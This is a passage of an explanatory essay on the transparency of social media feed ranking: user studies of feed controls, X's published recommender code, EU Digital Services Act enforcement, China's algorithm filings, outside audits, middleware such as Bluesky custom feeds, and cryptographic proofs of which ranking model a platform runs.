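Eslami and colleagues emailed their participants two to six months later, and 30 of the 40 replied. Twenty-one said they had started trying to influence what they saw. Thirteen had used Facebook's feed settings for the first time, mostly to sort posts by date. Ten had changed how they interacted with friends, for instance by liking fewer posts because each like might affect their feed, or by liking more posts to keep a friend visible. Three used Facebook less, and one participant, who felt lied to, had stopped using it altogether.

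Even if the ten who didn't reply had changed nothing, 21 of 40 participants did, which is more than half. But these changes were self-reported, and the study had no comparison group. It also combined all three treatments in a session of one to three hours: participants learned that Facebook filtered their feed, saw what it had filtered, and arranged an imaginary feed of their own. A sentence in a platform's terms of service is unlikely to have nearly as much effect.

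Many people try to steer their feeds without using the official controls. In interviews for *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), participants described lingering on posts they wanted more of, or even talking about a subject so that the platform would pick it up. Twelve had stopped using a platform or switched to another when its recommendations became repetitive or no longer matched their interests. One had watched a couple of videos about OpenAI, was then shown a large number of posts about AI, and stayed away until there were fewer of them. Some of these methods probably work and others probably don't, but users rarely get enough feedback to tell which.

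### How many people use the controls?

EU law requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that does not rely on profiling, but there seems to be no published figure for how many Europeans use one. Fabbri (2026) reports in *Ineffective by design* that in August 2025 the European Commission was still inviting bids for research to help it find out.

The available numbers come from other settings or measure something other than how ranking transparency affects users. People vs Big Tech's *Poll Shows 61% of EU Citizens Want Social Media Behavioural Profiling-based Recommender Systems Turned Off* (2024) is a campaign group's account of a YouGov poll. *Contesting personalized recommender systems* asked people what they would do. Ofcom's *Fewer than half of social media users find content controls effective* covers settings British users can adjust to manage what they see. The Knight-Georgetown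 Institute's *Measuring Risk* (2026) draws on internal documents from American lawsuits. The figure for X comes from the feed experiment by Gauthier and colleagues.

| Result | People | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 61% want profiling-based ranking turned off | 4,182 adults in the EU | A preference |
| About 20% would opt out of personalised ranking | 6,217 people in six countries | An intention |
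| About 24% were on the chronological feed before the experiment | 4,965 active American users of X | Use of a feed |
| 31% had ever used content controls | British social media users | Use of any such setting |
| About 1% used an optional reminder to take a break | Teenagers on Meta's platforms | Use of a wellbeing tool |

Telling a pollster that platforms should turn something off takes no effort, so the 61% is weak evidence of how many people would do it themselves. The figure for X shows that a large minority of active users, at least in one country, will use a chronological feed when it is easy to reach. The figure for Meta's break reminder, which is unrelated to ranking, suggests how few people may use a feature they have to find and switch on. Meta had predicted the low uptake accurately. KGI also reports that TikTok's leadership at first required that new screen-time tools reduce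 use of the app by no more than 5%.

Low uptake of a non-profiled feed can reflect a platform's design as much as its users' wishes. Until January 2026, Facebook and Instagram returned Dutch users to the profiled feed each time they reopened the app, and sometimes when they moved between its sections. An Amsterdam court found in October 2025 that this caused "choice fatigue" and ordered Meta to preserve users' choice. EDRi's *Court again rules in favour of Bits of Freedom* says that most Dutch users of the two apps have been able to choose between a profiled and a chronological feed since the beginning of 2026.

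Official audits can miss such problems. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) quotes Meta's auditor, EY, as confirming that the option on Facebook and Instagram was "directly and easily accessible". The Amsterdam court disagreed about several parts of both apps. YouTube's auditors, unlike Meta's, also checked that changing the settings changed the recommendations, but these checks do not establish whether ordinary users can find or understand the setting.

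Fabbri reports that Meta kept about 4% of users on the old interface until at least mid-March, which Meta said was necessary to fix bugs. If Meta chose these users more or less at random, it could compare the two groups to measure how much an easy, lasting choice increases use of the chronological feed.

When a platform does offer an alternative to its recommended feed, users may find it unattractive. Sitra's *How to turn off recommendation algorithms on the main social media platforms*, a guide from the Finnish innovation fund, calls Snapchat's alternative probably legal but "as bad an experience as possible", because it mixes friends' photos with other, unfiltered posts. A separate page for followed accounts can also seem redundant. People interviewed for *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* seldom opened theirs because the main feed already contained some of those posts.

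Platforms have recently given users finer control over their feeds. Trattner (2026), in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, describes settings Meta announced in October 2026 that let Facebook users say in their own words what they want to see. Facebook combines these instructions with its existing signals, and Trattner asks what happens when a user's later behaviour conflicts with the instructions. For example, a person may watch a frightening video to the end and still not want another. Instagram extended its topic controls to the main feed in June, but Bell (2026), in *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now*, found that users couldn't ask for more posts from the accounts they follow. In December, as part of a legal settlement, Instagram began to let American teenagers opt out of its algorithm (Bell, 2026, *US teens, and only teens, can now opt out*), though it is too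 early to know how many will.

### Satisfaction

Learning about the ranking upset many participants at first, but for most of them the feeling faded. When Eslami and colleagues showed 40 participants the posts that the ranking had hidden, 19 were dissatisfied or angry, especially when the posts came from close friends and family. By the end of the session, 21 had come to appreciate the filtering. Many of the hidden posts were birthday greetings and other exchanges between friends that didn't involve the participants. In the follow-up, 24 of the 30 who replied were at least as satisfied with their feed as before. The other six were less satisfied, partly because they now worried about what they were missing.

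Changing how a feed is ranked puts user satisfaction at more risk than explaining the ranking does. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, told Australian journalists in September 2026 that a chronological feed can reduce engagement by as much as half and sharply lowers satisfaction (Constantin, 2026, *Instagram's head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm*). He said that such a feed fills up with posts from companies, brands and publishers. Constantin thinks Mosseri has a point, but replies that these accounts post so much because Instagram's ranking rewarded them for it.

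Mosseri published no data, and he was arguing against a proposed Australian law. The fall in engagement is believable, because Facebook and Instagram users also spent less time on the apps when researchers moved them to chronological feeds in 2020. The effect on satisfaction probably depends on whether users choose the feed themselves. Among people in Ofcom's survey who had chosen to use the controls, 38% said their experience improved, 44% noticed no change and 2% said it got worse. A chronological feed could therefore be a bad default but still a good option for people who want it.

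The Ofcom figures also suggest that such controls have helped only about 12% of all users, since 31% have tried them and 38% of those saw an improvement.

Even willing users can find it hard to get the feed they want. Six participants in *PILOT* noticed, by reading their new feed, that a change had gone in the right direction but too far. One wanted a few food posts and got almost nothing but food. Four reset their feed or went back to an earlier version, so an undo button may help people more than a detailed explanation of how posts are scored.

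### After X published its code

X's release of its recommender code in January 2026 quickly led to a lot of confident advice for creators. One post with more than 350,000 views said that X would reward people who "conversate", according to Engadget. Another, with more than 20,000 views, recommended video, and a third warned that changing topics reduces an account's reach. John Thickstun of Cornell pointed out that the code did not support such tips. It did show that X filters out posts more than a day old, but he thought much of it was of no practical use to creators.

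Bekavac and Mayer describe the same problem with guides to the September 2025 code, which rely on introductory notes or isolated fragments. People also misread the score weights that X published in August 2026, concluding, for example, that one report cancels out 468 likes. Publishing correct numbers doesn't ensure correct beliefs, and it may even make a false belief more convincing, because the person spreading it can point to a line of real code.

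It is much less clear whether creators changed what they post. View counts measure interest in the advice, and nobody seems to have compared creators' posts before and after either release. People do act on theories about ranking, including wrong ones. Eslami and colleagues cite teenagers who added product names to their Facebook posts because they believed the algorithm favoured commercial keywords, and some participants in their study began to like their own posts to make them more visible. If enough creators on X followed bad advice, even followers who had never heard of the code would see the results.

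No one appears to have measured users' trust in X before and after a code release, although Musk published the code mainly to earn trust. Any increase in trust might rest on what Thickstun calls a "pretense" of transparency.

### Help from people who read the code

Ordinary users are more likely to benefit from transparency when someone else examines the platform for them. The August score weights let outsiders check an executive's claim about a "15x boost", and the code revealed a filter for posts about Brazil's elections. Most users don't need to understand such findings to benefit from them, but they benefit only if someone publicises the findings and the platform, a regulator or a court responds.

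Few researchers have used source code to audit algorithms. Bekavac and Mayer cite a 2025 review of 176 algorithm audits, only one of which inspected source code directly, and it concerned news apps, not a recommender system. One reason is that platforms have published little code, so more releases could make such audits more common.

The clearest improvement for users didn't depend on access to code. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital-rights group, could see from the apps that Facebook and Instagram kept discarding people's choice of feed, and its lawsuit gave most Dutch users a lasting choice. Researchers also didn't need the code to discover that Facebook gave misleading explanations of its advertisements, because they could buy advertisements and check the explanations against them. Code is most useful for finding things that leave no visible trace, such as an election filter or a hidden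 political label.

### An experiment on publication itself

No study seems to isolate the effect of publishing source code on ordinary users. The experiments above tested explanations, visualisations or controls. Comparing users before and after one of X's releases wouldn't isolate that effect either, because X was changing its feed during the same months.

An adequate experiment would randomly divide a platform's users into five groups. One would get no new information, and the others would get:

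- a notice that an algorithm ranks the feed
- a link to the code
- a plain-language account of the main rules and score weights
- the same account, with a control for changing the feed

Researchers could test understanding by asking people which of two posts would rank higher for them and checking their answers against the platform's actual ranking. They would record what people did over several months instead of relying on their memory, and ask about trust and satisfaction more than once. Ideally, some people in each group would have a worse feed, such as one that favours paying subscribers. If a disclosure raised trust in that feed as much as in the better one, it would have reassured people without helping them tell the two apart.

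To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups, at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about

n = 15.7 / d²

people in each group. For a difference of 0.1 SD, that is 1,570 per group, or 7,850 in all, which is fewer than the 9,386 people in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. But suppose only 5% of the people who receive a link to the code open it, and the code affects only them. An effect of 0.1 SD on those readers becomes an average of 0.005 SD for the group, and the experiment needs about 628,000 people per group. Only the platform itself could run it.

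This design would still miss effects that reach everyone, because people in every group would read the same news stories and see posts by the same creators. To measure those effects, a platform could randomise rules instead of people. Whenever X added a batch of ranking rules, it could randomly choose which to publish at once and which to publish six months later. Researchers could then compare how often outsiders found faults in each set, how often X corrected them, and how far creators adapted their posts to each rule. With perhaps a few dozen rules to compare, they would detect only large effects.

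## What else could check a platform's power over ranking?

Publishing ranking code limits only a platform's power to keep its rules secret. Lawmakers, researchers and software developers have proposed other checks, each of which limits a different power.

| Approach | Power it limits | Who has to act | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing code | Keeping the rules secret | The platform | Outsiders found unusual rules and checked an executive's claim |
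| EU disclosure and access duties | Refusing explanations, data or a feed without profiling | Regulators, courts and researchers | One fine on X, unrelated to ranking, and several unfinished cases |
| Filing with the Chinese state | Hiding an algorithm from the government | Platforms and regulators | Many filings, but little public evidence that users benefit |
| Outside testing | Denying what a feed does | Researchers and volunteers | Many measurements of real feeds |
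| Middleware | Choosing the order of posts | Platforms, outside developers and users | Tens of thousands of feeds on Bluesky, a fairly small network |
| Cryptographic proof | Running something other than the published system | The platform | Research prototypes |

### What EU law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) puts its heaviest duties on platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Three of its articles matter most for ranking.

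Article 27 of the DSA requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions, in plain language. The DSA Observatory's *The Regulation of Recommender Systems Under the DSA* explains that platforms offering a choice of settings must let users find it easily and change their selection at any time. But a platform can probably comply without publishing any score weights. For example, "We consider how likely you are to reply" would have described X's feed equally well when replies had a weight of 13.5 and when they had a weight of 5.

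Article 38 requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of each feed that does not use profiling, the automated use of personal data to predict someone's interests or behaviour, so they can't make personalised ranking a condition of using the service. It doesn't guarantee that the alternative is any good. In the Netherlands, it took a lawsuit to make Meta respect people's choice of a feed without profiling.

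Article 40 gives outsiders access to much more. Regulators can demand data and make a platform explain the design and logic of its ranking. *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, a guide from the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán, describes two routes for researchers. They can ask a platform directly for data that is already public, such as posts, or apply to a national regulator for access to internal data. Bekavac and Mayer note that the Act doesn't mention source code but that nothing in the second route excludes it.

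The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out the detailed rules for that route. Researchers can request records of what individual users saw, data used to personalise recommendations, and the results of a platform's own experiments. If Li and Gao had had X's results from testing a lower reply weight, for example, they would not have had to build a simulation. A platform can't automatically refuse a request on commercial grounds, but it can ask for stricter conditions, such as requiring researchers to work on a secure system that stops them copying the data.

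Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and disclose their funding, which leaves out most journalists and hobbyists. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2025) says that legal, technical and organisational barriers still hinder this kind of research.

The Act also covers services other than feeds. According to Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, the Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large services in August 2026, as a search engine. OpenAI therefore has to assess ChatGPT's risks to elections and public debate, among other things, which at least begins to address LeCun's worry about assistants.

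### How the EU has enforced the Act

On 5 December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, in its first decision that a platform had broken the Digital Services Act. BSS's *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations* (2026), an AFP report, gives the three grounds: the paid blue checkmark misled users, X's public archive of advertisements was not transparent enough, and X failed to give researchers access to public data. None of them concerned how X ranks posts, although researchers need public data to test the ranking.

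X appealed in February 2026 but also proposed changes, which the Commission accepted in July. X promised a better advertising archive, faster and free access for eligible researchers, and terms that no longer forbid those researchers to scrape (automatically collect) public data from the site. EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts X plan to comply with EU's Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that the board of national regulators had called the plan insufficient, mainly because of how X proposed to audit it. X has until about mid-January 2027 to carry out the changes, so it is too early to judge them.

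The cases on ranking have moved more slowly. The Commission opened an investigation into X in December 2023 and asked for internal documents on its recommender system in January 2025. A year later it extended the investigation to how X manages the risks from that system, including the switch to Grok-based ranking, according to PPC Land's *Europe confronts X over Grok risks*. On the same day it opened a separate case on whether X had assessed the risks of adding Grok to the platform, after people used the chatbot to make sexual images of real women and children. The older case was still unfinished in July 2026, and the Grok case was still open in early December.

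One difficulty is that the Act relies on platforms to assess their own risks first. Vergnolle (2026) reports in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that X's first three annual risk reports did not assess Grok. Outside auditors check compliance every year, but they can't force a company to change. Scott and Jahangir (2026) report in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that Pornhub's auditor rated it non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row, and the company still refused to verify ages across its site.

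The Commission's case against TikTok comes closest to regulating ranking itself. On 6 November 2026 it announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's "For You" feed breaks the Act by creating "rabbit holes". The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* explains that the more someone interacts with videos about sadness or body image, the more of them the feed recommends. TikTok can reply before the Commission makes a final decision, which can bring a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026) reports that in July the Commission also objected to Facebook's and Instagram's personalised recommendations, as part of a finding on addictive design.

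A regulator that can order changes to a feed also gains some power over what people read. President Trump described the Commission's fine against X as censorship, and the US State Department later sanctioned five people, including former EU commissioner Thierry Breton. The accusation doesn't fit the fine well, because X was fined over misleading checkmarks and missing data, which have little to do with anyone's opinions. It deserves more attention in the TikTok case, where officials have to judge how many sad videos in a row are too many. But companies can challenge the Commission in court. X is doing so, and Amazon and Zalando have appealed after losing their first challenges to being listed as very large platforms.

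### Filing algorithms with the Chinese state

China's rules on recommendation algorithms took effect on 1 March 2022. A company whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must file details with the Cyberspace Administration of China within ten working days of launching it. The filing covers the type of algorithm, where the company uses it, and its own assessment of the algorithm's safety. The regulator publishes only short descriptions. Its first public list, in August 2022, had 30 entries, including algorithms from ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent.

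Some of the duties resemble Europe's. Companies must tell users the basic principles of their recommendations and let them turn off personalisation. But the same rules require companies to uphold "mainstream values", which in practice the Communist Party defines.

Filing therefore limits a company's power by giving the government more. A Chinese official may know more about Douyin, ByteDance's Chinese version of TikTok, than any outsider knows about X, but a Chinese user can't find out whether the government has asked for a change in ranking. X's published filter for posts about Brazil's elections gave people that kind of information. For anyone who fears governments as much as companies, how much a platform discloses matters less than whether independent researchers, journalists and courts can see the disclosures.

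### Testing a feed from outside

Researchers can also study a feed by recording what it shows, and nearly all audits of algorithms work this way. One method is to create simulated accounts, often called sock puppets, that differ in one respect, such as the party whose videos they watch, and compare what the platform recommends to each. Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) did this on TikTok during the 2024 US presidential campaign. Accounts trained on Republican videos received about 12% more recommendations that matched their party than accounts trained on Democratic ones did.

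Simulated accounts allow controlled comparisons, but they may not behave like people. Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2024) dealt with this by having bots on YouTube first copy real users' viewing histories. Some bots then kept copying the user, while others only followed YouTube's recommendations. The bots that followed the recommendations watched less partisan videos on average, so the users' partisan viewing seems to have come from their own choices rather than the algorithm.

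Data donation uses real people's histories. EU privacy law gives people a right to a copy of the data a company holds on them, and volunteers can pass that copy on to researchers. Zannettou and colleagues (2023) collected 9.2 million video recommendations from 347 TikTok users in this way. But the volunteers may differ from typical users, and the platform decides what goes into the file. A viewing history also leaves out the videos the algorithm evaluated but did not recommend.

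Researchers can use a browser extension to record a feed as it appears or to change it, as Piccardi and colleagues did on X. In 2022, Mozilla used one to test YouTube's controls with more than 22,000 volunteers. The extension added a button for rejecting a video. Clicking it sent YouTube different kinds of feedback for different volunteers, and none for a control group. "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of unwanted recommendations, and "Not interested" prevented 11%.

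Source code could have shown that YouTube processes these signals, but not how little difference they make to the videos people get. Bekavac and Mayer point out that tests on outputs, in turn, can establish that a system behaves in some way but not why. Researchers can combine both methods, for instance by testing whether a suspicious rule in the code has any effect.

Platforms can make outside testing difficult. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers using a browser extension to study political advertising. X ended free access to its data for academics in 2023, and Meta closed its research tool CrowdTangle a year later (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). Extensions also don't work inside phone apps, where most people read their feeds. Outside testing is the best-supported check on false claims about a feed, but it needs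 legal protection, and researchers who find a problem can't order the platform to fix it.

### Letting users choose who ranks their posts

In 2020, a Stanford working group led by the political scientist Francis Fukuyama proposed requiring platforms to let other companies filter, label or rank their posts, an approach called middleware. The platform would keep the accounts, the posts and the connections between users. A user might choose a service run by a newspaper, a church or a university. The group thought that breaking up the big platforms would be slow and might not help, since network effects could produce another giant. It also didn't want governments to decide what people see.

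Fukuyama compares the platforms' power to a loaded gun left on a table. The person sitting there today may not pick it up, he argues, but nobody should rely on that. Middleware addresses this danger more directly than published code does, because it lets users who distrust the owner's ranking replace it without losing their friends on the platform.

The law professor Daphne Keller supports middleware but has identified several practical problems. A service that ranks your feed needs to see your friends' posts, including private ones, and your friends haven't agreed to share them with it. Somebody also has to pay for the ranking and for checking posts in many languages, and a platform that relies on advertising won't want to share its revenue. Restricting middleware to public posts would solve most of the privacy problem, but the service would then be much less useful on Facebook than on X.

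Other critics fear that people will choose services that only tell them what they want to hear. Milli and colleagues' re-sorted Twitter feeds give some reason for this worry, because they may have contained more posts that users agreed with. However, a feed that maximises replies isn't neutral either, and it isn't obvious that a feed a company fills with quarrels is better for democracy than a bubble people choose for themselves.

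Since 2023, the social network Bluesky has offered something close to middleware by letting anyone build a feed. When a user opens a feed, Bluesky's app requests an ordered list of post identifiers from the feed's own server. Bluesky then fetches the posts and applies its moderation. Posts and likes on Bluesky are public, so the feed's developer doesn't need access to anyone's private messages, though the developer can learn who opens the feed and when.

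Balduf and colleagues (2024) counted about 40,000 custom feeds on Bluesky, so the technology works and many people want to build with it. The count doesn't measure how much people read the feeds. Many feeds collect posts on one subject, such as birds or astronomy, rather than re-ranking everything a user follows. A single outside service, Skyfeed, hosted most of the 40,000, probably because it let people make a feed without writing code or running a server. Middleware can therefore create new gatekeepers, although a user can leave a feed far more easily than a social network.

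Getting middleware onto platforms that don't want it is the harder problem. In 2021 Facebook banned Louis Barclay, a British developer, for an extension that emptied people's news feeds by unfollowing everyone at once. Article 38 of the DSA doesn't help, because it lets the platform build the alternative itself. A government would have to require the largest platforms to admit outside ranking services and set rules on privacy and payment. Bluesky's experience suggests that this is technically possible, but doesn't show what would happen on a platform that resisted.

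### Proving which code runs

X ranks its feed on its own servers, so it could publish one set of rules and run another. Users can't build and run the feed themselves, as they can with an open-source program they download. *Platformer*, a technology newsletter, reported in February 2023 that Twitter's engineers had multiplied the scores of Musk's posts by 1,000 after he complained about his reach. Readers of a published formula would not have known about a private exception like that.

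A platform could use cryptography to prove which model ranked a set of posts. It would first publish a commitment, a short string calculated from its ranking model and score weights. The string reveals nothing about them, but the platform can't later substitute a different model without the mismatch showing. When it ranks posts, the platform would also produce a zero-knowledge proof, data that anyone can check to confirm that the scores came from the committed model. The checker never sees the model or the user's history. This would protect trade secrets and privacy, which are the platforms' two best reasons for secrecy.

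Proofs are fast to check but slow to make. *ZKML* (Chen and colleagues, 2024) produced them for single runs of several models, including the one behind Twitter's recommendations. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) took just under 15 minutes to produce a proof for one run of a language model with 13 billion parameters. Newer methods are presumably faster, but Twitter had about a second and a half to assemble a whole feed.

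Suppose a proof takes one minute of computing per post. A feed with 1,500 candidate posts would then need 25 hours. To prove all five billion feeds that Twitter produced each day, the company would need more than five billion machines. It could instead prove a random sample. If it broke its own rules in a fraction f of feeds, the chance that n random checks would catch it at least once is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

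If X cheated in 1% of feeds, 300 checks would catch it about 95% of the time, but if it altered only one feed in a million, they would almost certainly miss it. Each check takes 25 hours, so running 300 a day would require about 313 machines, which a large company could afford. X would also have to commit to every feed before learning which ones the checkers would pick. Otherwise it could follow the rules only when tested, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did in emissions tests.

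A valid proof shows that the platform ran a particular model on particular inputs, but not that the inputs were accurate. If an employee falsely marks a politician's account as spam, the committed model may push the account down as designed, and the proof will still be valid. A proof also doesn't make a biased model fair. And a platform that runs dozens of experiments at once would need a commitment for each version of its model.

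Special chips can also verify which code a platform is running, and they slow the computing down much less than a zero-knowledge proof does. The chip measures the software as it loads and signs a statement of what is running, which outsiders can compare with the published code. Apple uses a system of this kind for the servers that handle some of its AI requests. However, people have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to break such chips.

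No large platform seems to offer either kind of proof for its feed. For now, a regulator with legal powers is the more practical way to find out what code a platform runs. The DSA lets the Commission inspect a company's premises and demand explanations of its algorithms, so officials could compare X's public repository with the system on X's servers and ask who changed the inputs. The public would have to trust those officials, whereas anyone could check a cryptographic proof.
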